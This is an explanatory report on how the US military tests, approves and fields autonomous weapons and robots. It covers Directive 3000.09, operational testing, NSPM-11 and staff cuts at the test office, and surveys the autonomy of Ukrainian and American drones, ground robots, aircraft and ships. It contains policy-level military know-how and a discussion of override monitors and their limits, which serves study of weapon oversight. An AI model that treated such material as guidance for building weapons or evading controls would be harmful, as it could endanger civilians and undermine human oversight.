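American troops have several times received equipment before anyone had tested it properly. The Army and Marine Corps rushed the M16 rifle to Vietnam in the mid-1960s, and it jammed in combat. After the early trials, the Army had switched to a cartridge powder that made the rifle fire faster and left more residue, but it let the manufacturer, Colt, use the old powder in acceptance tests. Many soldiers did not get cleaning kits. Marines died next to rifles they had taken apart to clear a jam. In 1967 a congressional subcommittee wrote that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition problem "borders on criminal negligence". Chrome-plated chambers, a redesigned buffer and regular cleaning later made the rifle reliable.

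Steckler notes that the Army issued soldiers untested body armour in the early 2000s. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the Army had not tested one design of protective plate properly. In January 2009 the Army withdrew more than 16,000 sets, though it disputed the finding and insisted that the plates were safe.

By the decision rule, the rifle was the worse mistake. Soldiers already had the M14, which was heavy and hard to control in automatic fire but worked, so a few more months of testing would have done them little harm. Many soldiers at the start of the Iraq war, however, had no plates that could stop a rifle bullet, so a plate of uncertain quality was probably better than none. Similarly, a robot that takes over a deadly supply run can be worth using before its developers fully understand it, but a robot sentry that replaces a competent human guard should have to meet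 a much higher standard.

### Do tolerated failures teach anyone anything?

Permission to fail speeds up development only if the developers find out about the failures. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a decade in which they often did not. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. But the Army promoted people who reported success, and junior leaders had no good way to report problems to those in charge. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the programme in 2024, and kept it until 2025.

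The Ukrainian soldier's approach has a similar weakness. If a unit stops using a drone, the manufacturer may see orders drop without learning why. Ukraine's points system, which rewards units for video of verified strikes, probably skews the record further toward successes, because a crew earns nothing for uploading a miss. Suppose 40 of 100 drones fail, and crews report every success but only one failure in four. The developer sees 10 failures in 70 reports and concludes that the failure rate is 14 percent, when it is actually 40 percent.

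Companies are tempted to hide failures too. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had sent federal investigators a false report about the San Francisco accident, leaving out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. But the rules that make testing expensive for a taxi company also require it to keep records that its engineers can use. A taxi and its sensor logs usually survive a collision. When an attack drone fails over enemy territory, its log is lost unless the drone can transmit the data first, which jamming may prevent.

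## What must the Pentagon establish before it fields an autonomous weapon?

Many of the safety rules that bind companies don't apply to the American armed forces, but Congress and the Pentagon have set others for them. Before fielding a new weapon, the armed forces generally have to test it in combat-like conditions and have lawyers review it. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

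Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to an area of countryside, searches for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it finds without an operator's approval. Under Directive 3000.09 the drone is an autonomous weapon, because the operator has chosen a type of target and a search area rather than particular launchers.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

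- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. A drone with terminal guidance belongs here if its pilot picks the target.
- Weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator has to supervise them, and they may engage only objects, not people. The Phalanx gun fits this description.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects.
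- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disrupting their electronics.

The launcher-hunting drone fits none of these exemptions. Adding a supervisor would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. A robot gun that guards a base would also need senior review if it could choose to fire at people.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines, so the Army can field a driverless supply truck or a load-carrying robot dog without any of these approvals. Those are the military robots that most resemble civilian ones.

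### What the reviewers have to verify

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. All three officials at each review have to approve. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them.

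| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations have confirmed this, with the actual controls and training |
| Failures | The design makes unintended attacks less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
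| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

In the first review, the officials also check that the weapon would stay within the area and time its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. The design and the plan for using the weapon must account for risks to anything that is not a target.

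The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the human judgment it requires is broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the "appropriate" level is deliberately flexible. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report by NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is true of semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive also sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without an operator in the loop.

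The directive also doesn't set a maximum failure rate. It calls for the risk of unintended attacks to be "acceptable" while the weapon still does its job, and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The reviewers could therefore approve a drone that often misses, but they should be much stricter about one that often attacks the wrong vehicle.

Any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. The waiver removes the two senior approvals and their checklist, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain.

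It is hard to say how much the senior review slows developers. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it. The outlet reasoned that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The prospect of review may also have led developers to leave the choice of target to an operator, which would delay autonomy even if the Pentagon never rejected a weapon.

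### From the test range to the lawyers

Once the launcher-hunting drone has its first approval, the Army and the manufacturer begin developmental testing. To find out whether the drone meets its specifications, they control the conditions and change one thing at a time. They might measure how far away its camera can recognise a launcher, then repeat the flights in rain.

Federal law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. For the drone, ordinary soldiers would operate it while other troops jam its signals, hide their launchers and put out decoys. The manufacturer's staff may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A computer simulation cannot replace the field test.

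DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, must approve the plan for such a test if the programme is large enough or is on the office's oversight list. Its director then reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A major programme cannot go beyond a low initial rate of production until the director has reported. The director has no veto, though, so the Pentagon can still buy a weapon that the director has found ineffective.

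A cheap drone may fall below the cost threshold for a major programme. The directive still requires realistic testing, but the service that wants the drone also judges the results unless DOT&E chooses to oversee it.

The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could direct it at a military target. They can answer these questions for an ordinary shell largely from its design, but for the launcher-hunting drone they need tests that show how often it mistakes a fire engine for a launcher, and their review can be no more reliable than those tests.

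### Why learning systems strain the process

Testers can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a learning system may encounter. Suppose the drone's performance depends on eight conditions, such as weather, terrain, jamming and the launcher's camouflage, and each can take four values. That gives 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. To test each one 30 times, the Army would need about two million flights.

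A few dozen carefully chosen test flights can include every pair of conditions at least once, such as snow with heavy jamming. This catches a fault that always appears when two particular conditions coincide. It can miss a fault that needs three conditions or appears only occasionally, and it cannot catch one that depends on a condition that testers did not list. Unlisted conditions are a particular problem with neural networks because developers often don't know which features of an image the network relies on.

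Software updates cause another difficulty. The Congressional Research Service explains that a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. A drone that kept learning during a campaign would soon differ from the one that was tested. Developers can freeze the network before testing and release any later training as a new version, but each version then needs its own tests. If developers finished a version every month and testing took 300 flights at 20 a day, soldiers would get each version 15 days after it was finished.

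The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and tests after every change to make sure that safety features still work. A big enough change to the algorithms, the targets, the surroundings or the expected enemy countermeasures also requires two new senior approvals. An enemy who finds an effective enough countermeasure could therefore force a weapon to go through the whole process again.

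Enemies can also make test results misleading. A failure rate measured on a test range predicts the rate in war only if similar situations come up about as often in both. Suppose the drone fails in 1 percent of its tests, always because a certain kind of net covers the launcher. An enemy who discovers this will put a net over every launcher, and the drone may then fail almost every time. The marines who got past an AI camera in cardboard boxes had found this kind of weakness. Driverless taxis largely avoid this problem because other road users rarely study how to make them crash.

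### How the Pentagon tests them now

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook on developmental testing followed in early 2025. In both, testing continues throughout a system's life. Under the directive, testers must likewise use simulation and other automated tools wherever feasible, to repeat old tests cheaply after each update, and must check whether the weapon has begun to behave in new ways. After the main operational test, they collect data from weapons in service.

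The best-known American trial of this approach used the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that software can fly. Beginning in December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights.

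This is good evidence that a team can change flight software quickly without losing the aircraft. It is weaker evidence about the launcher-hunting drone, because a small drone has no room for a pilot who could take over, and the flight tests didn't require the software to tell a launcher from a fire engine.

Engineers can also add a simple, well-tested monitor that can override a complicated system. American F-16s have carried one since 2014. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over and pulls up. A similar monitor could stop the launcher-hunting drone from leaving its assigned area or attacking after a deadline. But a monitor that had to determine whether an object was a launcher would need to be about as sophisticated as the drone's recognition software, and just as hard to test. Monitors are therefore much better at limiting where and when a weapon attacks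 than what it attacks.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may remain classified. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That goes further than the 2023 directive, which calls for testers to confirm that AI is robust according to its design requirements. The broader definition is also harder to test against, because nobody can list all the conditions that the designers did not intend.

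The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should make testers' work easier, because if the Army builds a weapon around a commercial model, the supplier should not be able to replace the version that passed the tests without telling anyone.

### What testing costs

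RAND estimates that testing accounts for about 21 percent of the cost of developing a fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for a guided weapon. For a missile that costs $1 billion to develop, testing would cost about $150 million. If the Pentagon then spends $5 billion buying the missiles, testing makes up only about 2.5 percent of the $6 billion total.

The delay from testing can matter more than the expense. The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter first flew in October 2013, only about 18 months after the contract, partly because its builders adapted an existing civilian helicopter. The Navy finished operational tests at sea in 2018 and cleared it for service in 2019. Testing caused only part of the delay, since the Navy also had trouble making the right ships available. Still, the six years from first flight to clearance are longer than ChatGPT-style chatbots have existed, and software that old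 would be badly out of date.

THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles, took even longer. The Army awarded the main contract in 1992 and formed the first battery in 2008. Testing such weapons is expensive because each attempt uses up an interceptor and usually a target missile. But much of the delay came from rushing. Between 1995 and 1999 the interceptor missed its target six times in a row. In 1998 a panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, called the approach a "rush to failure" and criticised the programme for starting flight tests before it had done enough ground testing. THAAD hit its target twice in 1999. Engineers then redesigned it, and flight tests did not resume until 2005.

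The Fire Scout was a fairly ordinary aircraft whose approval took years, whereas THAAD was new and difficult, and more early testing would probably have saved time. A drone that chooses its own targets is more like THAAD, even if it is inexpensive.

### Fewer testers and an overdue directive

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut DOT&E's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. His memorandum allowed the office 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. That is about half of the 94 government employees it had before, so the 74 percent figure presumably includes contractors. Hegseth described much of the office's work as redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

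The cut reduced DOT&E's ability to check the services' work but did not abolish any tests. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own operational test agencies, which plan and run most tests, and the law still requires the director's report on major programmes. DOT&E had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, so the cut would leave one person for every four or five. It could also slow some programmes, because fewer people now have to approve the same test plans, unless they approve them with less scrutiny or the office oversees fewer programmes.

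President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, ordering an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by September 3) and a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 rules seem to remain in force.

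The memorandum could support either a stricter or a looser directive. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption, and it orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But it also requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable and controllable. The outcome depends largely on whether the Pentagon regards the senior review as an unnecessary barrier. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger of an update that speeds up fielding by compressing tests, and asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks (Gallego, 2026).

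### The case for speed

The administration argues that delay is dangerous too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum describes the previous administration's policy as outdated and burdensome, and argues that good AI can protect troops and reduce harm to civilians. If that is right, soldiers and civilians die while a useful weapon waits for approval. The Pentagon has applied the same reasoning to defences against drones. A spokesperson for the task force in charge contrasts a "slow-moving bureaucracy" with a "fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth's guidance, which he reissued with corrections in November, aims to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding such defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

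The new Autonomous Warfare Command is working to a similar timetable. Its planners want it to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, a year after Hegseth announced it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

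Supporters of speed can also point out that rules go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be out of date after six months. A test range also cannot reproduce everything an enemy will do, so a weapon may improve faster once soldiers are using it. Ukraine's two-week approvals are based on that idea.

Former directors of DOT&E object that the smaller office cannot do the independent checking Congress created it to do. A service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has good reasons to want it to pass. The Army's habit of promoting people who reported success with its Apache and Shadow pairing shows what can happen without an outside check. Independent testers also help people who want to move fast, because a commander deciding whether to accept a risk needs an honest estimate of its size.

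Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the coming update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. But soldiers' desire for reliable weapons did not stop the Army from sending them to Vietnam in the 1960s with a rifle that jammed.

The case for speed is strongest for cheap weapons whose targets a person has chosen, because a unit can stop using a bad one. It is much weaker for the launcher-hunting drone. If that drone has a hidden tendency to attack fire engines, the unit may find out only after it has killed a fire crew. A whole batch of drones with the same software may also attack fire engines on the same day.

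### How much freedom do the rules leave?

The Pentagon's rules only slightly reduce the freedom that civilian law gives most military robots. Unarmed robots are outside Directive 3000.09, and drones with terminal guidance are exempt from senior review. Engineers can also experiment a good deal before the first senior review, because formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, or later still in a major programme. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding under the directive, so the Army could take an unapproved prototype on manoeuvres, but it would need the approvals or a waiver to send it to war.

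The rules are much more demanding for weapons that choose their own targets in an attack. Someone other than the developer must test these weapons against people who are trying to fool them, and three officials must approve them twice. Household robots don't have to meet either requirement, so the armed forces may face a harder path here than many companies do.

Even so, the senior review is probably not the main reason such weapons are rare. Russia does not have to follow the Pentagon's directive, so if the review were the main obstacle, Russia should be well ahead by now. But CSIS found that no country had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though its account of Russian autonomy is inconsistent.

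## What can military robots do now without a human operator?

Software now does several jobs for drone pilots in Ukraine, such as picking out vehicles in the video and steering the drone for the last few hundred metres to a target. People still fly small drones to the target area, drive nearly all the ground robots and choose what to attack. Larger aircraft and ships can go much longer without anyone steering them, but most of these are still in trials.

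### Small attack drones

The pilot usually chooses the target, and software then steers the drone to it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes a flight with the VGI-9, a common guidance system. The pilot flies the drone to the area by live video. If jamming weakens the signal, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed zone. The pilot then finds a target, checks it on an enlarged picture and locks on. From there the software steers, even if the video and control link fails, and it can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the drone's aim towards a weaker part of a tank.

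The software has to work alone only briefly. According to CSIS, Russian portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. During that time the software has to keep the same object in the middle of the picture, which is far easier than finding it. Terminal guidance also helps when nobody is jamming, because the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and a fast vehicle will have moved by then.

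Target recognition helps robots search for targets. CSIS found that its typical range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre, and up to two kilometres in good conditions. One Ukrainian product, ZIR, fits the camera and computer into a module the size of a bar of soap and can tell tanks, artillery, trucks, civilian cars and infantry apart.

Recognising a type of object is not enough to decide whether to attack it. A burnt-out tank looks much like a working one, and a man carrying a pipe like a man carrying a rifle. Steckler explains that such judgements need more sophisticated models that combine images with reasoning in language, and that these models exist mostly in simulations and demonstrations. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes.

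Navigation without GPS is harder than terminal guidance because errors have time to build up. If a drone relies on inertial navigation, a constant error b in its measured acceleration puts its position off by ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone is half a metre off after ten seconds and 1,800 metres off after ten minutes. Developers therefore add a camera and software that tracks how features on the ground move between frames to work out the drone's own movement, a method called visual odometry. Its errors also accumulate, though more slowly, so some systems correct them by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground.

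Skydio, an American company that first developed its tracking software to film athletes, had sent roughly 1,000 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine by early 2025. The drones used visual odometry, which Skydio could originally make work only below 30 metres because the cameras could not pick out enough detail from higher up. The company has since raised the limit to 300 metres. Fog, darkness, snow and shelling that changes the landscape still make such methods unreliable.

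Long-range attack drones avoid many of these problems because their task is simpler. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so it doesn't need a pilot or have to recognise anything. CSIS counted about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Shahed-type drones may be the most numerous military machines that travel long distances with nobody steering, but the basic version works more like an old cruise missile than a driverless taxi.

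### How much does the guidance help?

CSIS estimated in March 2025 that guidance raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If the estimate is right, units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The estimate comes from interviews, some of them with companies that sell guidance systems, rather than from a trial that flew both kinds of drone under the same conditions. It also measures whether drones reach their targets, not how much damage they do. A guided drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

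How much guidance helps also depends a good deal on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $300, the price The Fourth Law charges. Without the module, a pilot who succeeds 15 percent of the time uses about $3,300 worth of drones per hit, and an expert who succeeds 40 percent of the time uses $1,250 worth. With guidance that works 75 percent of the time, a hit costs about $1,070. So guidance saves a lot of money for units with inexperienced pilots but, unless jamming is heavy, not much for units with the best ones.

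Later evidence covers how widely armies use such guidance, not how well it works. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). That goal would have meant about a million guided drones. In August 2026, Steckler said only that "many" of the small drones now use some AI, and that most are still only as effective as their pilots.

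Many units have chosen a simpler solution to jamming, flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, and radio jammers cannot block it. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. But it keeps a person in control for the whole flight, even under the jamming that was expected to force armies to adopt autonomy.

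Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025, which also suggests that the software has not replaced their skill. CSIS reported that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, but according to Steckler, soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. The two figures can differ this much because locking on to a target is a small part of the job. If software had taken over the difficult parts, Ukraine could presumably shorten the training.

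### Swarms and whole missions

In a true swarm, drones would share what they see and divide the targets among themselves, whereas a hundred drones with a hundred pilots make a mass attack. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that drones in a swarm would also have to avoid hitting one another. In early 2025 CSIS found only small experiments of this kind. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which would benefit from excitement about drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated". Steckler adds that swarms in Ukraine still have at least one pilot, and that the links between drones are vulnerable to jamming.

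Russia's V2U is the main candidate for a single drone that can carry out a whole attack without a human operator. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the V2U can search for and choose targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer. Russia has not published how often the drone finds a real target or attacks the wrong thing. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether commanders can rely on the V2U or Russia is testing it on live targets.

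Recognizing targets is easier for drones that hunt other drones, because the sky has fewer things to confuse them. Ukraine recently used an AI-powered interceptor to bring down a jet-powered Russian Geran-5 for the first time, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Perennial Autonomy, a company connected with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, developed the interceptor. Autonomy is more useful against fast targets, since a pilot with delayed video has little chance of steering into a jet.

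### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November 2026, according to defence ministry figures reported by UNITED24 Media. Missions rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, or more than 1,000 a day. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) lists monthly figures that rise every month from January to August, so the growth does not come from one unusual month. Units log the missions in Delta, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, check them. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, but a fourfold rise is probably mostly real.

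Ukraine's ground robots carry ammunition, water and food over the last few kilometres to the front, where drones would attack a truck, and bring wounded soldiers back. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's monthly robot deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later.

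Nearly all of this is teleoperation. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the robots tend to automate specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen, but do not drive themselves. A year earlier, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous ground navigation. The robots also move on wheels or tracks, so they can't reach some places that a soldier could reach by climbing or wading. In November, a photographer in the Donetsk region took a picture of soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand.

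Remote control makes the robots only slightly less useful, because their main purpose is to keep people out of range. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots that his comrades sent for him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre trip. In another rescue, in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to travel about 12 kilometres each way. The robot and the wounded man it was carrying both survived a drone strike and a brief loss of the radio link.

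Autonomy would probably free up relatively few operators in Ukraine. If a mission takes three hours on average and occupies three people, 1,060 missions a day would require about 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts, a small number for an army of several hundred thousand. The stronger reason to automate is that a self-driving robot would not stop in the open whenever it lost its signal.

On April 13, 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, for the first time in the war. The Russian soldiers there surrendered. According to IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first*, aerial drones found the targets and mapped the defences, and then remotely operated robots advanced and fired into the trenches. Experts who spoke to The Moscow Times considered the announcement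 mainly a PR move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

It was still an achievement, since no Ukrainian soldier had to cross the ground in front of those trenches. But operators drove the robots, much as they had in December 2024, when dozens of ground robots and drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi. The newest combat robots have a little more software. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and an AI-assisted aiming system on the Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast, but Bidochko describes the gun as remotely operated.

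Russia also uses ground robots, though their number is uncertain. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 of them in 2026, but its General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026). A hit does not always destroy a robot, which may explain part of the difference.

The Pentagon has started later and is buying different machines. It allocated more than $115 million to ground-robot programmes in 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Experience Prompts Pentagon to Expand UGV Use* (2026). The Marine Corps put about $92 million into ROGUE Fires, a truck-sized vehicle that carries two anti-ship missiles and has no crew in a cab. Some of its driving software comes from Kodiak AI, which also develops driverless freight trucks. The Marines and the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment plan to buy Overland AI's IBEX supply vehicle. Overland AI also won contracts worth more than $34 million in August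 and September to clear minefields and other obstacles.

Croxton (2026) points out in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many American ground robots are more complicated than the cheap ones Ukraine buys. One of them, IBEX, is supposed to find its way across country without constant supervision, which hardly any Ukrainian robots are designed to do. Ukraine is far ahead in routine use, while the United States is trying to achieve more autonomy with far fewer vehicles.

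### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force wants uncrewed escorts that fly alongside its fighters and carry extra sensors or missiles. The first prototypes were General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which flew that October. Anduril said that even on its aircraft's first flight, a person gave the command to go and software worked the controls. In combat, a fighter pilot would assign tasks, such as searching the airspace ahead, and a person would authorise any use of weapons. The Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026 and has spoken of eventually having about 1,000 such escorts.

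In an Australian test in December 2025, a similar aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, destroyed a target drone with a live missile. A crewed fighter tracked the target and shared its position, and the crew of a radar aircraft gave permission to shoot. The test showed that such an aircraft can get into position and fire a missile, but people set up and approved the engagement.

Software can also handle violent manoeuvres. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, though the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position. In 2023, AI flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in mock dogfights, coming within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at a closing speed of up to 1,200 miles per hour. But a dogfight between two known aircraft in clear air does not require the software to avoid bystanders or work out who the opponent is, which are the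 tasks that make most attacks difficult to automate.

### Ships and submarines

The open sea is one of the easier places for a machine to run by itself, because it has plenty of room and other ships are usually visible from far away. In 2021 the Pentagon reported that *Nomad*, a test ship, had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California with software in control for 98 percent of the way. People took over for the Panama Canal. Two years later, four of the Navy's test ships crossed the Pacific and visited Japan and Australia. In August 2025 DARPA christened *Defiant*, a 180-foot ship with no space for a crew.

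A long voyage raises mechanical problems that better navigation cannot solve. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into the engine's air intake. On an ordinary ship, the crew cleans up and makes repairs. There is no obvious answer for a ship without a crew, and the problem matters more for an expensive ship than for a boat the navy expects to lose.

Small drone boats have had a mixed record. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In June 2026, according to Defense One, a Navy drone boat rescued a helicopter crew from the sea, apparently for the first time. The rescue shows the boat was useful, but not how much of the rescue its software handled. Ukraine's sea drones have sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea, mostly with operators steering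 them over satellite links.

Underwater vehicles need autonomy more than any other military robots, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater. An operator can give instructions before the vehicle dives and collect the results when it surfaces, but usually cannot steer it in between. In September 2025 Australia signed an A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of Anduril's Ghost Sharks, which are large uncrewed submarines. The purchase could become one of the clearest cases of a military buying long-duration autonomy for regular service rather than trials.

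### What the Pentagon has bought

American drone programmes mostly set targets for quantity and speed of delivery, which can be met without much autonomy. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, which was to deliver "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most of them were Switchblades, which let an operator watch the video and choose the target.

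Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The programme didn't have its own budget line and took money from the services, which then insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services picked the aircraft, and its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition. These problems have little to do with AI, and solving them would have increased the number of Switchblades without making them more capable.

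The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme holds contests for contracts worth more than $1 billion in total. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with the British-based Skycutter, won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up. Judges scored entries on criteria including ease of use and speed of production. The winning drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, stays connected to its pilot by a fibre-optic cable.

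LUCAS, a cheap long-range attack drone, is the Pentagon's best recent example of fielding a weapon quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were using the drone in the war with Iran less than a year later. But much of the work went into reverse-engineering a proven design, the Iranian Shahed, and a drone of this type can be useful with very little AI.

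The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator in late 2025, may get much more money. It started with $225 million, and CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. Congress will decide how much of that the group gets.

The Pentagon is also reorganising. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to have some of the powers of a military service, including control over what it buys. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) describes the plan to put engineers and companies in direct contact with the soldiers who use their products. The services are setting up careers in robotics.

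The command is not yet fully set up. A memorandum of November 30, which Vincent obtained, gives the Pentagon until January 7 to nominate a commander. The initial operational capability planned for October 2027 is an organisational milestone, so the command could reach it even if all its drones have human pilots.

Militaries may not use AI software even when it is available. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler.

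### Why large machines get more autonomy

The most autonomous military machines tend to be large and expensive, while the most numerous ones are cheap and have pilots. This is partly because small onboard computers limit what software a machine can run. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models that run on these computers perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene run too slowly on them for a drone in combat. A bigger computer would use more power and add weight, as would the extra cameras or laser sensors that make navigation more reliable, and added weight reduces the drone's range or the amount of explosive it can carry.

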